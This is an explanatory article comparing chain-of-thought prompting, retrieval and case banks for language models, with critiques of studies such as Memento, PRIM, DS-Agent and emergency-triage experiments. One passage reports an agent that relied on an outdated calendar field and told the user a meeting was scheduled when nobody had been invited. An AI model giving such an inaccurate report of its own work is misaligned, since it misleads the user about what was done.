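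In one example, a user asks whether a debtor who misses a court's 25-day deadline automatically goes on a blacklist. The Lawyer finds the relevant rule, which makes blacklisting depend on whether the debtor is able to pay. It then searches for the definition of ability to pay, for exemptions and finally for a precedent. The system answers that blacklisting isn't automatic. A single search using the original question could easily have missed the definition and exemptions.

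The Lawyer first learns from search sequences generated by another model. The retrieved text is not a training target, so that the model learns how to search instead of memorising statutes. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model tries several sequences for each question. Correct answers, useful evidence and well-written queries raise its reward, and repetitive searching lowers it.

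Pang and colleagues evaluated the system on two Chinese legal benchmarks, LawBench and LexEval. The table shows the average of the benchmarks' own scores and the scores of an automated judge:

| System | Documents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 27.85 |
| R-Search, trained to search for general questions | Yes | 45.59 |
| Qwen3-8B with legal training | No | 45.88 |
| Qwen3-8B with plain retrieval | Yes | 55.91 |
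| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 56.87 |
| Legal-R1 | Yes | 60.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | No | 66.47 |

Legal-R1 scored 4.37 points higher than Qwen3-8B with plain retrieval, a baseline that uses the same underlying model and a hybrid search that matches both words and meanings. This comparison is a better measure of what learning to search added than the 14.69-point lead over R-Search that the paper highlights, because R-Search is a different model, with 7 billion parameters. Plain retrieval had already raised Qwen3-8B's score by 28 points. R-Search scored 10 points below Qwen3-8B with plain retrieval, so training a model to search does not guarantee that it will beat good ordinary retrieval in a new field.

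Most of the 4.37 points probably came from imitating the example searches, since the system scored 59.98 after that stage and reinforcement learning added just 0.30. On LawBench, Legal-R1 averaged 2.33 retrieval and reasoning turns and about 10,900 tokens per question, compared with 0.35 turns and 5,200 tokens for plain retrieval. More searching doesn't fully explain the advantage. On LawBench's own scoring, a version that always searched three times got 54.65, while the full system, which decides when to stop, got 57.36. But the fixed version also had a different prompt, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

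Legal training without documents raised Qwen3-8B's score from 18.04 to 55.51 on LexEval but only from 24.70 to 26.24 on LawBench, where plain retrieval raised it to 52.02. Training would therefore have looked at least as valuable as documents in a study that used only LexEval, and almost useless in one that used only LawBench. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, warns that gains credited to better reasoning may come from the prompt, the retrieval or the structure of a particular benchmark.

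DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, which has 284 billion parameters, beat Legal-R1 by 6 points without any documents. It also served as the automated judge and might have favoured its own answers, but it still led by about 5 points on the benchmarks' own scores. Neither it nor GPT-5.4 mini could search the legal collection, so the comparison does not show how much a stronger model would gain from the same statutes and precedents.

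## Accuracy when solved cases are added

In most published experiments, adding solved cases has raised accuracy by a few points. An apparent exception is Memento, a research agent from August 2025, which averaged 66.6 on seven sets of factual questions, compared with 37.7 for chain of thought with RAG and 23.6 for chain of thought alone. But most of Memento's lead comes from sources other than solved cases, so these scores do not provide the direct comparison that Hatalis and colleagues lacked.

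### How Memento works

Memento divides the work between two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, the planner, breaks a question into subtasks. The reasoning model o4-mini, the executor, carries out each one with tools such as web search, a page reader and a program for running code. The planner then reads the results and either writes a new plan or gives the final answer.

Only the planner uses cases. After finishing a task, Memento stores the task, the plan, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. It keeps the failures so that the planner also has examples of plans that didn't work. Zhou and colleagues describe the planner with the formula that all three approaches share, but in practice the program pastes the few highest-scoring cases into one prompt.

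Memento has two ways of scoring cases. The simpler version compares the embedding of the new task with those of the stored tasks. The other trains a small neural network to estimate Q, the probability that a given case will lead to a successful plan for a given task. After each task, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, in which r is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

loss = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q)

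If the network estimated 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the plan succeeded and 1.61 if it failed, so a confident mistake changes the network much more. In the triage example, a network like this might learn that cases with a matching complaint lead to the right level more often than those with a matching pulse. Nobody would have to choose the weights by hand, but the nurse could no longer check why case A came first by adding up a weighted score.

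### The headline comparison

The seven question sets are Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA. Bamboogle has 125 questions and each of the others has 512. The score is F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer and penalises both missing and extra words.

| System | Model | Where it could look things up | Average F1 |
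|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Qwen2.5 7B | Nowhere | 23.6 |
| Chain of thought with RAG | Qwen2.5 7B | A local document collection | 37.7 |
| Memento | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | The live web and its case bank | 66.6 |

Zhou and colleagues copied the scores for the first two systems from *DeepResearcher* (2025), which used a small open-weight model from 2024, instead of running the systems themselves. They mention this in the table's caption, but it is easy to miss. Memento also had live search, a planner and several other tools, so the systems differ in nearly every respect.

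Memento's ablation shows how much the choice of model matters. With no tools, plan or cases, o4-mini scored 48.8, 11 points more than Qwen2.5 7B scored with documents.

### Adding one part at a time

The ablation starts with o4-mini alone and adds one part at a time. It reports F1 and a second score from GPT-4o-mini, which checks whether the answer matches the reference in meaning.

| Version | F1 | Judge's score |
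|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 48.8 | 62.8 |
| With live tools | 30.8 | 60.7 |
| With live tools and planning | 59.9 | 72.2 |
| With live tools, planning and cases | 66.6 | 80.4 |

The last row is not comparable with the others. According to the caption of the headline table, the averages are weighted by the size of each question set. The scores for the individual sets confirm this for every system except the full version of Memento, whose F1 of 66.6 is an unweighted average of seven scores. Bamboogle, the smallest set and the one with Memento's highest F1, therefore counts as much as sets four times its size. With weighting by size, Memento has an F1 of 64.2 and a judge's score of 78.9. Adding cases then raises F1 by 4.3 points instead of 6.7, and the judge's score by 6.7 points instead of 8.2.

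With that correction, Memento's lead over plain chain of thought is 40.6 points. Replacing Qwen2.5 7B with o4-mini accounts for 25.2 points, tools and planning for 11.1, and solved cases for 4.3, about a tenth of the lead. This breakdown is rough, partly because adding the planner also adds a second model, GPT-4.1.

The oddest result is the 18-point fall in F1 when o4-mini gets live tools. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to data contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen these questions or their answers in training and so could do better from memory than by searching. The judge's score also fell on Natural Questions, from 70.1 to 55.3, and on TriviaQA, from 89.1 to 80.7, which fits this explanation.

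On 2Wiki, however, tools lowered F1 by 11.2 points while raising the judge's score by 10.2, which contamination doesn't explain. The answers seem to have become more accurate but less like the reference in wording. Longer answers would lower F1 even when they are correct. If the reference is "Boardwalk club", the answer "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club" is correct, but its F1 is only 40% because of the extra words. Across all seven sets, the judge's score fell by just 2.1 points, so most of the fall in F1 probably comes from how the model phrased its answers.

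The same pattern appears on SimpleQA, the set of short but difficult questions, where planning raised F1 by 32.5 points but the judge's score by only 4.9. The judge's score is therefore the better guide to what each part contributed.

Adding cases improved results on both measures and on other tests. On SimpleQA, cases raised the judge's score from 89.7 to 95.0, cutting errors by about half. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, they raised it from 17.4 to 24.4. The versions with and without cases used the same models and tools, so this is good evidence that the case bank helped this agent.

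The gain from adding cases is weaker evidence that the agent learned from relevant experience. Zhou and colleagues did not test random cases, so some of the gain could come from seeing any example of a good plan. *MementoGUI* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, controls for this by giving the agent an unrelated past episode. The version with cases also has the advantage of information about which plans succeeded, and its prompts are longer. When *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) rebuilt Memento's case bank for maths problems, it limited the retrieved cases to 4,000 tokens and, to match the other methods, to three cases.

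Comparisons that hold the model fixed tend to produce smaller gaps than those in Memento's headline table. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) tests several memory methods on one model at a time, using six benchmarks that include TriviaQA and GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. With GPT-4.1-mini, the paper's own method beat G-Memory, an established alternative, by 2.6 to 4.2 points on average.

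### How many cases, and how much practice

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of cases in the prompt:

| Cases retrieved | F1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 72.2 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 78.2 |
| 16 | 63.9 | 78.1 |
| 32 | 63.9 | 78.1 |

Accuracy was highest with four solved cases, but only slightly. Most of the gain came from the first case, and the differences after that are small enough to be noise. A hospital building a similar system could start with one or two cases per patient, which a nurse would also find easier to check than 32.

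A case bank is supposed to become more useful as it grows. To test this, the researchers ran Memento for five rounds:

| Version | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without cases | 78.65% | 84.47% |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84% | 84.85% |
| Cases chosen by the trained network | 80.46% | 85.44% |

The version without cases improved by 5.8 points, more than either version with cases, so the rise in scores can't be credited to the case bank. The researchers nevertheless present it as evidence that memory can improve an agent without retraining its model. The best version's lead shrank from 1.8 points to about 1.0. The researchers don't explain why an agent without a case bank would improve. Each round may have repeated the same questions, with the score counting every question answered correctly so far. A second attempt could then raise the score even if the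 agent had learned nothing.

The researchers attribute the slowdown to the case bank filling up quickly, because they had only about 3,000 questions and later rounds brought few new situations. If they are right, the experiment is a poor test of long-term learning. A hospital sees new patients every day, so its case bank might keep improving for longer.

The test on unfamiliar datasets is more convincing. The researchers filled the case bank using Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2Wiki, then tested the agent on MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA with four cases per question. Cases raised the scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The bank held no attempts at the test datasets, so the agent could not have looked up an earlier attempt at the same question. It may have reused a method, such as finding a film's director before looking for the director's birthplace. However, all seven datasets ask factual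 questions, so the agent did not have to learn a new kind of task.

Memento also ranked first on GAIA's public validation questions, scoring 87.88% with three attempts per question. With one attempt, the same pair of models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored 70.91%. Zhou and colleagues report no GAIA score without cases, so neither score measures what the cases contributed.

Adding more reasoning to a case-based system does not necessarily improve accuracy. In the GAIA tests, replacing GPT-4.1 with the reasoning model o3 as planner lowered accuracy from 70.91% to 63.03%. With Qwen3 32B as planner and o4-mini as executor, switching on the planner's slow thinking mode lowered accuracy from 53.94% to 40.61%. The researchers read the logs and found that o3 often skipped the plan and answered directly, or wrote plans so long that they misled the executor.

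### Adding one past case to chain of thought

Yin and Leake call their program PRIM, for Prior Response and Interaction Memory. Their 2026 experiment is much simpler than Memento's, which makes it easier to interpret. The baseline is a chain-of-thought prompt that tells the model to think step by step, and PRIM adds one retrieved case before the same prompt.

They tested six models, all released between 2023 and 2025, on high-school questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. There were 687 history questions, 750 science questions and 548 maths questions. Each cell shows accuracy without a case, then with one:

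| Model | History | Science | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.6% → 80.3% | 66.9% → 64.3% | 61.9% → 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.1% → 85.0% | 83.3% → 85.6% | 83.0% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% → 82.1% | 67.5% → 68.4% | 58.0% → 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1% → 90.5% | 86.5% → 86.5% | 82.3% → 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.8% → 90.4% | 89.6% → 89.6% | 89.8% → 90.7% |
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | 88.2% → 88.9% | 91.6% → 91.1% | 78.8% → 90.9% |

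Accuracy rose in 14 of the 18 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in two. The average gain was 1.9 points. Only four of the differences were significant by McNemar's test. If adding cases had no effect, about one of the 18 would be significant by chance, so cases probably do help some models in some subjects. But a developer couldn't rely on an improvement, especially in science, where the average gain was close to zero.

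The largest gain was 12.1 points, for phi-4 on maths. Without solved cases, phi-4 scored higher than all the other models on science but lower than three of them on maths. It may have had trouble with the format of the maths questions, and a solved example may have shown it how to respond. If so, a random maths case would have helped about as much as a similar one, but Yin and Leake didn't test this.

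PRIM's cases also record whether each earlier answer was right, information the baseline was not given. Exam answers can be marked against a key, but in a hospital someone would have to mark each triage decision, perhaps weeks later. Yin and Leake suggest that stored cases could make a model's answers more consistent even without feedback, but they have not tested this. Running PRIM with the verdicts and corrections removed from its cases would show how much of the gain depends on them.

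Another problem with the history questions is that some of them share a passage. In the example from President Johnson's veto of the Reconstruction Acts, GPT-4.1 nano first had to choose the twentieth-century position most like the one in the passage. It chose wrongly, tried again, and settled on a dissent defending individual rights. A later question asked which president had written the passage. Without the case, the model misidentified the text as Andrew Jackson's attack on the Bank of the United States, but it answered correctly when it had the case, with its earlier analysis of the passage, to work from.

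This is a sensible use of memory, but it is closer to rereading notes on a text than to learning from a similar problem. PRIM searches for the most similar earlier question, so it is likely to match questions that share a passage. All six models improved on history, as we would expect if shared passages helped. But shared passages can't explain the whole result, since all six also improved on maths.

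Yin and Leake also gave the model a second attempt after a wrong answer. This version stored a case only if one of the two attempts was correct, and only first attempts counted towards the score. It was significantly better than the simpler version in three of the 18 comparisons and slightly, but not significantly, worse in six, five of which were in history. Yin and Leake suggest that the longer cases may distract the model, or that discarding unsolved cases removes useful warnings.

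PRIM doesn't search a document collection, so these results can't show whether a past case is more useful than a textbook page. The legal system CBR-RAG provides partial evidence on this question.

### Legal text alone or the whole case

In 2024, Wiratunga and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B did better with each full CBR-RAG entry or with only its supporting legal text, which is ordinary RAG with short passages. The full entry adds a question, its answer and a list of names and other identifiers.

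They scored each answer by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer. Without any retrieved text, Mistral scored 0.8967. The other scores depend on the model used to compute the embeddings for the search:

| Search method and entries retrieved | Supporting text alone | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one | 0.8986 | 0.9068 |
| LegalBERT, one | 0.9020 | 0.9043 |
| AnglEBERT, one | 0.9121 | 0.9074 |
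| BERT, three | 0.9007 | 0.8998 |
| LegalBERT, three | 0.9034 | 0.9045 |
| AnglEBERT, three | 0.9092 | 0.9141 |

The full entry did better than the supporting text alone in four of the six pairs. On average, the supporting text raised the score by 0.0076 and the full entry by 0.0095, so the text alone gave about four-fifths of the benefit. The best version with full entries was significantly better than no retrieval. The researchers don't report a test of full entries against supporting text, and with only 32 test questions, the small difference could easily be due to chance.

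The scoring makes even the larger differences hard to interpret. In one entry, the court held that "reasonable grounds" for a search require specific facts, not just a person's location or behaviour. An answer saying that location and behaviour are enough would be wrong, but it might get a high similarity score because it would use most of the same words. Mistral also wrote the test questions and their reference answers, answered the questions, and computed the embeddings for scoring. This could favour answers that sound like Mistral over answers that are legally correct.

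The test also made retrieval unusually useful. Wiratunga and colleagues created each question from a pair of entries that mentioned the same law, so the store always contained the information needed to answer it. Real clients ask questions that no stored entry covers. The experiment tests the solved question separately from the supporting text, but it is too small and its scoring too crude to show that the solved question helps.

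### Guidelines and past patients in emergency triage

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), a study from Hong Kong, comes much closer to the comparison that the hospital in the running example needs. Wong and Wong tested DeepSeek-V3 with official triage guidelines, with past patients, with both and with neither. All four versions used the same basic reasoning structure, and they correspond to the four of the eight conditions that have reasoning steps on.

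The test set contained 236 real visits to one emergency department in 2023. Two experienced nurses independently assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (critical) to 5 (non-urgent), and a third settled their disagreements. The case bank held 3,000 visits to the same department in 2024.

The full system first summarises the nurse's notes and selects up to two relevant sections of the guidelines. It then predicts which medical specialty the patient needs and searches for similar past patients in the same age group and specialty. The model makes one recommendation each from the general definitions of the levels, the guideline sections and the past patients. Finally, it chooses a single level and explains which evidence mattered most.

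| Measure | Neither source | Guidelines and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.801 | 0.902 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The version used here weights errors by the square of their size, so placing a level 2 patient at level 4 counts four times as much as placing the patient at level 3. Weighted kappa between the two nurses was 0.887.

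When Wong and Wong tested each source separately, the version with only cases came second and the one with only guidelines came third, ahead of the model with neither. Guidelines helped most with level 1, where clear rules describe life-threatening conditions, while cases helped most with levels 3 and 4, where patients vary more and the rules leave more to judgment. This is the best evidence so far that documents and cases contribute different things. It goes further than Wilkerson and Leake's triage experiments, which had no version with guidelines.

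Only the combined system was significantly better than the plain model, which had neither source, but the choice of test made that almost inevitable. The test ranked the four versions in each of five runs. With so few runs, the average ranks of two versions must be about 2.1 places apart for the difference to be significant. Even if the version with cases alone had come second and the plain model fourth in every run, they would have been only two places apart. The result is therefore not evidence that cases alone don't help. Comparing the versions patient by patient would have used the data much better.

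Cases may also have helped for a reason other than their similarity to the new patient. Without cases, DeepSeek-V3 tended to rate patients as too urgent. Levels 3 and 4 make up 91% of the case bank, and cases helped most at those levels. Seeing several past patients at these levels might have corrected the model's tendency even if they had little in common with the new patient. The study reports no control that uses random cases and none that copies the most similar patient's level, so this explanation remains possible.

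The case bank also differs from the one in the running example. It records the level a nurse chose at the time, but not what later happened to the patient, and nobody checked the old decisions. Case A would appear in it as a level 3 patient, with no record of her heart attack. If the system matched the new patient to her, it could repeat the nurse's mistake. It would learn how this department usually triages patients, which helps it choose the same levels as the department's nurses but doesn't necessarily make its decisions safer.

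To check safety, Wong and Wong compared the decisions with what happened to 226 of the patients. Of the 130 who needed hospital admission or other substantial treatment, the combined system placed 124 at levels 1 to 3, compared with 122 for the model alone and 117 for the nurses who originally saw them. The two-patient difference between the combined system and the model alone was not significant. The benefit was clearer for the 96 less serious patients. The combined system placed 77 of them at levels 4 or 5, compared with 66 for the model alone.

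A system that raises fewer false alarms can also miss more urgent patients. When the researchers grouped levels 1 and 2 together, the model alone recognised all 46 patients who belonged there, while the combined system missed three. The difference could be due to chance, but this group includes patients like the man with chest pressure, so a hospital would want to test the system on many more of them before relying on it.

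## Moving each approach to a new domain

Wong and Wong's triage system could search 3,000 past visits to the department where they tested it. A new department, such as a children's unit at the hospital in the running example, would have no past visits to search, which would affect the three approaches very differently.

The hospital can use chain-of-thought prompting from the first day because it only has to rewrite the prompt. The model may have learned a lot about sick children in general from its training, but not the unit's own rules.

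RAG can use those rules as soon as the unit has a manual to search. The search also has to match the staff's wording to the manual's. A nurse might write that a baby is "off feeds", while the manual refers to "reduced oral intake". Software has the same problem. *DomAgent* (Wang, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches based on text similarity often miss the packages and functions that a specialised program needs. Until the children's manual exists, the system has to rely on parametric knowledge or search the adult manual, which could be worse. A pulse of 130 is normal in a young baby, but the adult rule would put that baby at level 3.

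CBR needs solved cases with known outcomes. Bergmann and colleagues note that older systems also took considerable work to set up. A language model can do some of that work, but it can't supply the outcomes. With no cases in its bank, the system is just the language model. The hospital could borrow cases from another children's hospital, although its patients and rules may differ.

### Finding the crossing point

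A learning curve plots a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test patients against the number of cases or documents supplied, which shows how the system adapts. The adaptation ratings in Hatalis and colleagues' table are not based on such a curve.

In the earlier invented example, the document system got 70% of children's triage levels right using the adult manual. The case system got 63% right, rising to 72% with 100 children's cases. Suppose its accuracy with n cases follows this curve:

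accuracy = 81 − 18 × 2^(−n/100)

Each additional 100 cases then halves the remaining gap to 81%. The case system matches the document system when 18 × 2^(−n/100) = 11, so n = 100 × log₂(18/11) ≈ 71 cases.

That comparison is unfair to the document system, which is still searching the adult manual. If a children's manual raises its accuracy to 76%, the crossing point moves to 185 cases. Each case also records which level proved correct, and staff could give the document system the same feedback by revising the manual whenever outcomes show that a rule is wrong. If this makes its accuracy 79 − 3 × 2^(−n/100), the crossing point moves to 291.

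| Outcomes collected | Case system | Adult manual | Children's manual | Children's manual, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 72.0% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 76.5% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| 400 | 79.9% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 78.8% |

If the unit learns the outcomes of 20 children a week, the three crossings come in the fourth, tenth and fifteenth weeks. By then, the case system has made more mistakes. Even if every child became a case, nearly 1,100 children would pass through before its total of correct answers caught up with the revised manual's. It therefore makes sense to start with documents and collect cases in the background.

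A page and a case are not equivalent units, so it also helps to plot accuracy against the staff hours spent on each store.

### Logical fallacies in a new subject

Real curves don't always rise. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies*, trained three small language models to sort flawed arguments into thirteen types, such as false causality. The case-based versions retrieved a similar past argument and combined it with the new one before classifying it. The researchers trained the models on arguments about everyday topics, then also tested them on arguments about climate change. The scores below are F1, which here combines precision and recall across the thirteen types. Each cell shows the score without cases, then with them:

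| Model | Everyday topics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.599 → 0.657 | 0.217 → 0.270 |
| RoBERTa | 0.560 → 0.619 | 0.200 → 0.245 |
| BERT | 0.586 → 0.611 | 0.120 → 0.200 |

Cases improved all six scores, though the researchers reported the best of several settings, which slightly overstates the gains. On everyday topics, the retrieved argument matched the new one's type at most 27.7% of the time, far below ELECTRA's 66.4% accuracy with cases, so the models were not simply copying the retrieved argument's type.

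Cases raised the models' scores on the new subject but generally didn't reduce the drop from their scores on the old one, so whether they helped the models adapt depends on how adaptation is defined. ELECTRA's score dropped by 0.382 without cases and 0.387 with them. RoBERTa's drop also grew slightly, and only BERT's shrank.

Sourati and colleagues also varied the size of the case bank for ELECTRA. The model did best with 10% of the cases and got gradually worse with 40%, 70% and 100%, though it always beat the version without cases. They suggest that a larger bank makes the model too sensitive to incidental details. A hospital that expects performance to rise smoothly as it adds cases, as in the invented example, could therefore never reach the crossing point.

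### DS-Agent's two stages

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DS-Agent*, describe an agent that builds machine-learning models from a written description of a task. To avoid starting with an empty case bank, they collected winning teams' reports and high-scoring code from 12 competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site.

In the development stage, the agent worked on 12 tasks. For each one, it retrieved five cases, chose the most promising, planned an experiment, and wrote and ran the code. It then used the result to reconsider its choice of case and try again, for five rounds in all. Whenever the result improved, it stored the task and code as a new case. In the deployment stage, the agent worked on 18 other tasks. For each one, it retrieved one of its own stored solutions and adapted it in a single attempt, with no chance to run the code and revise it.

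With GPT-4, DS-Agent produced a working model within the allowed number of steps 100% of the time in development, and in a single attempt 99% of the time in deployment. Neither figure measures how accurate those models were.

In development, the baseline was ResearchAgent, an earlier agent without a case bank. In deployment, the baselines were the same language model with no example and with a random stored solution. The better of these two reached 60% with GPT-4 and 56% with GPT-3.5, while DS-Agent reached 85% with GPT-3.5. The comparison with a random solution, which the Memento and PRIM experiments lacked, is good evidence that retrieving a similar solution mattered. Adding more than one solution to the prompt made GPT-3.5 worse.

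The evidence on quality is more mixed. Guo and colleagues compared DS-Agent with AutoGluon, a conventional tool for automating machine learning, on four tasks. They say that DS-Agent with GPT-4 clearly beat AutoGluon on two and matched it on the others. That is consistent with the best of DS-Agent's five runs, but its average was better than AutoGluon's on one task and worse on three. The agent also used test data to decide which solutions to keep, so its development scores are probably too high. This doesn't affect the 100% and 99% figures, which count only whether the code worked.

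In deployment, the agent's stored solutions were more useful than the Kaggle material on nearly all tasks. This is close to a comparison of cases with documents, but the solutions were also code in the format the agent had to produce. All 30 tasks involved text, tables or time series, so the experiment tested new tasks in a familiar domain. Memento's test was similar, because its unfamiliar datasets all consisted of factual questions.

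### Systems from 2026

Stocker's data-science agent runs on a model small enough for a company to host itself, which would suit a hospital that can't send patient records to a cloud provider. The agent uses a filter with five checks to choose which solutions to keep in its case bank, along with their code and validation scores. Stocker designed the bank to carry experience from one competition to another but has tested it only with cases from the same competition, so how well it adapts to a new domain is unknown.

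DomAgent tackles the vocabulary problem with a knowledge graph, a map of a field's concepts and the links between them. For programming, the graph connects packages with their functions. The agent first finds the relevant packages in the graph, then favours code examples that use them. Wang and colleagues also use the graph to keep the case bank small, by choosing examples that cover as many packages and kinds of function as possible.

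They built the bank from 300 problems in a data-science benchmark and tested the agent on the other 700. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 30.4% to 40.5%, and GPT-4o's from 51.0% to 58.6%. On a Volvo task, writing code to handle 776 signals from trucks' internal networks, GPT-4o's score rose from 71.2% to 98.0%. General training data probably contains little about Volvo's signals, which would explain the larger gain. But the results don't show how much of the gain came from the graph and how much from the cases, and a search of Volvo's documentation might have helped as much.

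Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, use past cases to train a model instead of retrieving them for each answer. Past attempts show how hard each request was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and which parts of a tool call tend to go wrong. The training reward discourages long reasoning on easy requests. If a correct answer is worth 2 points and the reply is 50% over its length allowance, the reward falls to 1 for a request with difficulty 0, but only to 1.8 for one with difficulty 0.8. The method raised accuracy by up to 5.85 points and shortened reasoning by 26%. However, the model has no case to show the user, and a new set of tools may require more training.

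### Stored errors

A case bank that grows from the system's own work can also fill up with its mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. They compared four rules for what to store:

| What the agent adds to its bank | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
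|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent that stored every task and its output did worse than one that stored none. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any errors. To confirm that errors were spreading, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's retrieved solutions with correct ones. The original agent fell further and further behind this corrected version both when it stored everything and when a language model chose what to store.

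The strict rule worked best, but it needs someone to establish the correct answer. The agent with the fixed bank got no such feedback, so part of the strict rule's advantage comes from that extra information, as in the example of the children's manual.

Expert feedback can also cause problems. McConomy and colleagues describe a companion study in which an expert corrected a risk-assessment system over successive rounds. At first, the main problem was that the system retrieved the wrong risks. By the second round, it was that the expert and the system were each overcorrecting in response to the other. In triage, a nurse might complain that the system underrates chest pain. The system could then put every child with a sore chest at level 2, and underrate chest pain again after the nurse objects. McConomy and colleagues conclude that storing feedback needs safeguards, but they give no error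 counts and don't report testing a remedy. One safeguard would be to rerun the system on a fixed set of past patients after each round of feedback, before accepting the changes.

A model can also draw the wrong lesson from an accurate case. From case A, it might conclude that sweating patients with a normal pulse can wait, even though the full record shows a heart attack. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language-model judge attributed 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often because the item was wrong.

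Their remedy, WikiTrace, links every lesson to the record of the attempt it came from. It prompts the agent to check that record if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or came from a failure. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. With lessons alone, it failed 6.5% of the tasks it could normally solve without memory, and the links cut this to 4.5%. When run again without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of those tasks, so an evaluation that attributed every new failure to memory would wrongly include failures due to chance.

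### Outdated cases

A correct case can become wrong when its environment changes. In *Experience Rot* (2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues tested six models on a calendar, a task list and a mail program. After an agent completed one task, the researchers changed a detail of the program without announcing it, and the agent attempted a similar task. In one example, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The agent still wrote "attendees", and the calendar ignored the unknown field. The agent then told the user that the meeting was scheduled, although it had invited nobody.

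In some tests, the program's documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or 4 is the most urgent. Agents with up-to-date experience succeeded every time, those with no experience 63% of the time, and those with outdated experience 23% of the time.

Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks, while agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100%. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. A hospital that combines a current manual with old cases can't assume that the model will notice when the two disagree.

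Announcing the update barely helped. Telling the agent to read the documentation helped only if the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the saved result afterwards worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

### When the bank gets too large

As a case bank grows, its drawbacks can come to outweigh its benefits, which CBR researchers call the swamping problem. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a conversational system that had stored 675 entries but retrieved only five at a time. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 58% as conversations passed 100 turns. Across the paper's experiments, about 6% of attempts repeated an approach that had already failed.

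Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of deleting cases. One removes cases that the agent rarely retrieves, and the other removes cases that have led to poor results. The table shows accuracy, with the final number of cases in brackets, when the check against the correct answer decided what to store and which results were poor:

| Cases deleted | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
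| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both methods combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting rarely used cases shrank the bank by 60% to 83% with little loss of accuracy. Deleting cases with poor results raised accuracy for all three agents. But when a language model judged the results, these deletions lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes removed useful cases. Xiong and colleagues also sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group at a time to simulate a change of domain. Accuracy generally stayed close to that of an agent given the tasks in mixed order.

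*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) describes a simpler version that uses two counters per case to record how often the system succeeds and fails after retrieving it. If the system retrieved case A for 12 patients and got 9 right, the case's score is 9 / 12 = 0.75. In a small experiment, the scores of outdated cases fell to 0.17, while those of useful specialised cases stayed at 0.77. But the score doesn't show that the case caused the result. A case retrieved only for difficult patients could score badly even if it helps, so a person should review low-scoring cases before the system deletes them.

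Other methods reduce memory size or token use. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that keeping entries according to their estimated future value made the memory 2.7 times smaller. *Memory as a Controlled Process* trains a small controller to decide when to search, merge or delete entries. With GPT-4.1-mini, this method used 10.9% to 24.1% fewer input tokens than G-Memory while improving accuracy.

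### Keeping documents up to date

A document collection is usually easier to correct than a case bank. If the children's unit changes its fever rule, someone edits one page, removes the old version and updates the search index. The case bank may hold hundreds of decisions made under the old rule, and each may still look like a good match. Bergmann and colleagues propose storing a source and a confidence score with every document and case. If each case also recorded which version of the manual applied, the hospital could find the affected cases as soon as a rule changed.

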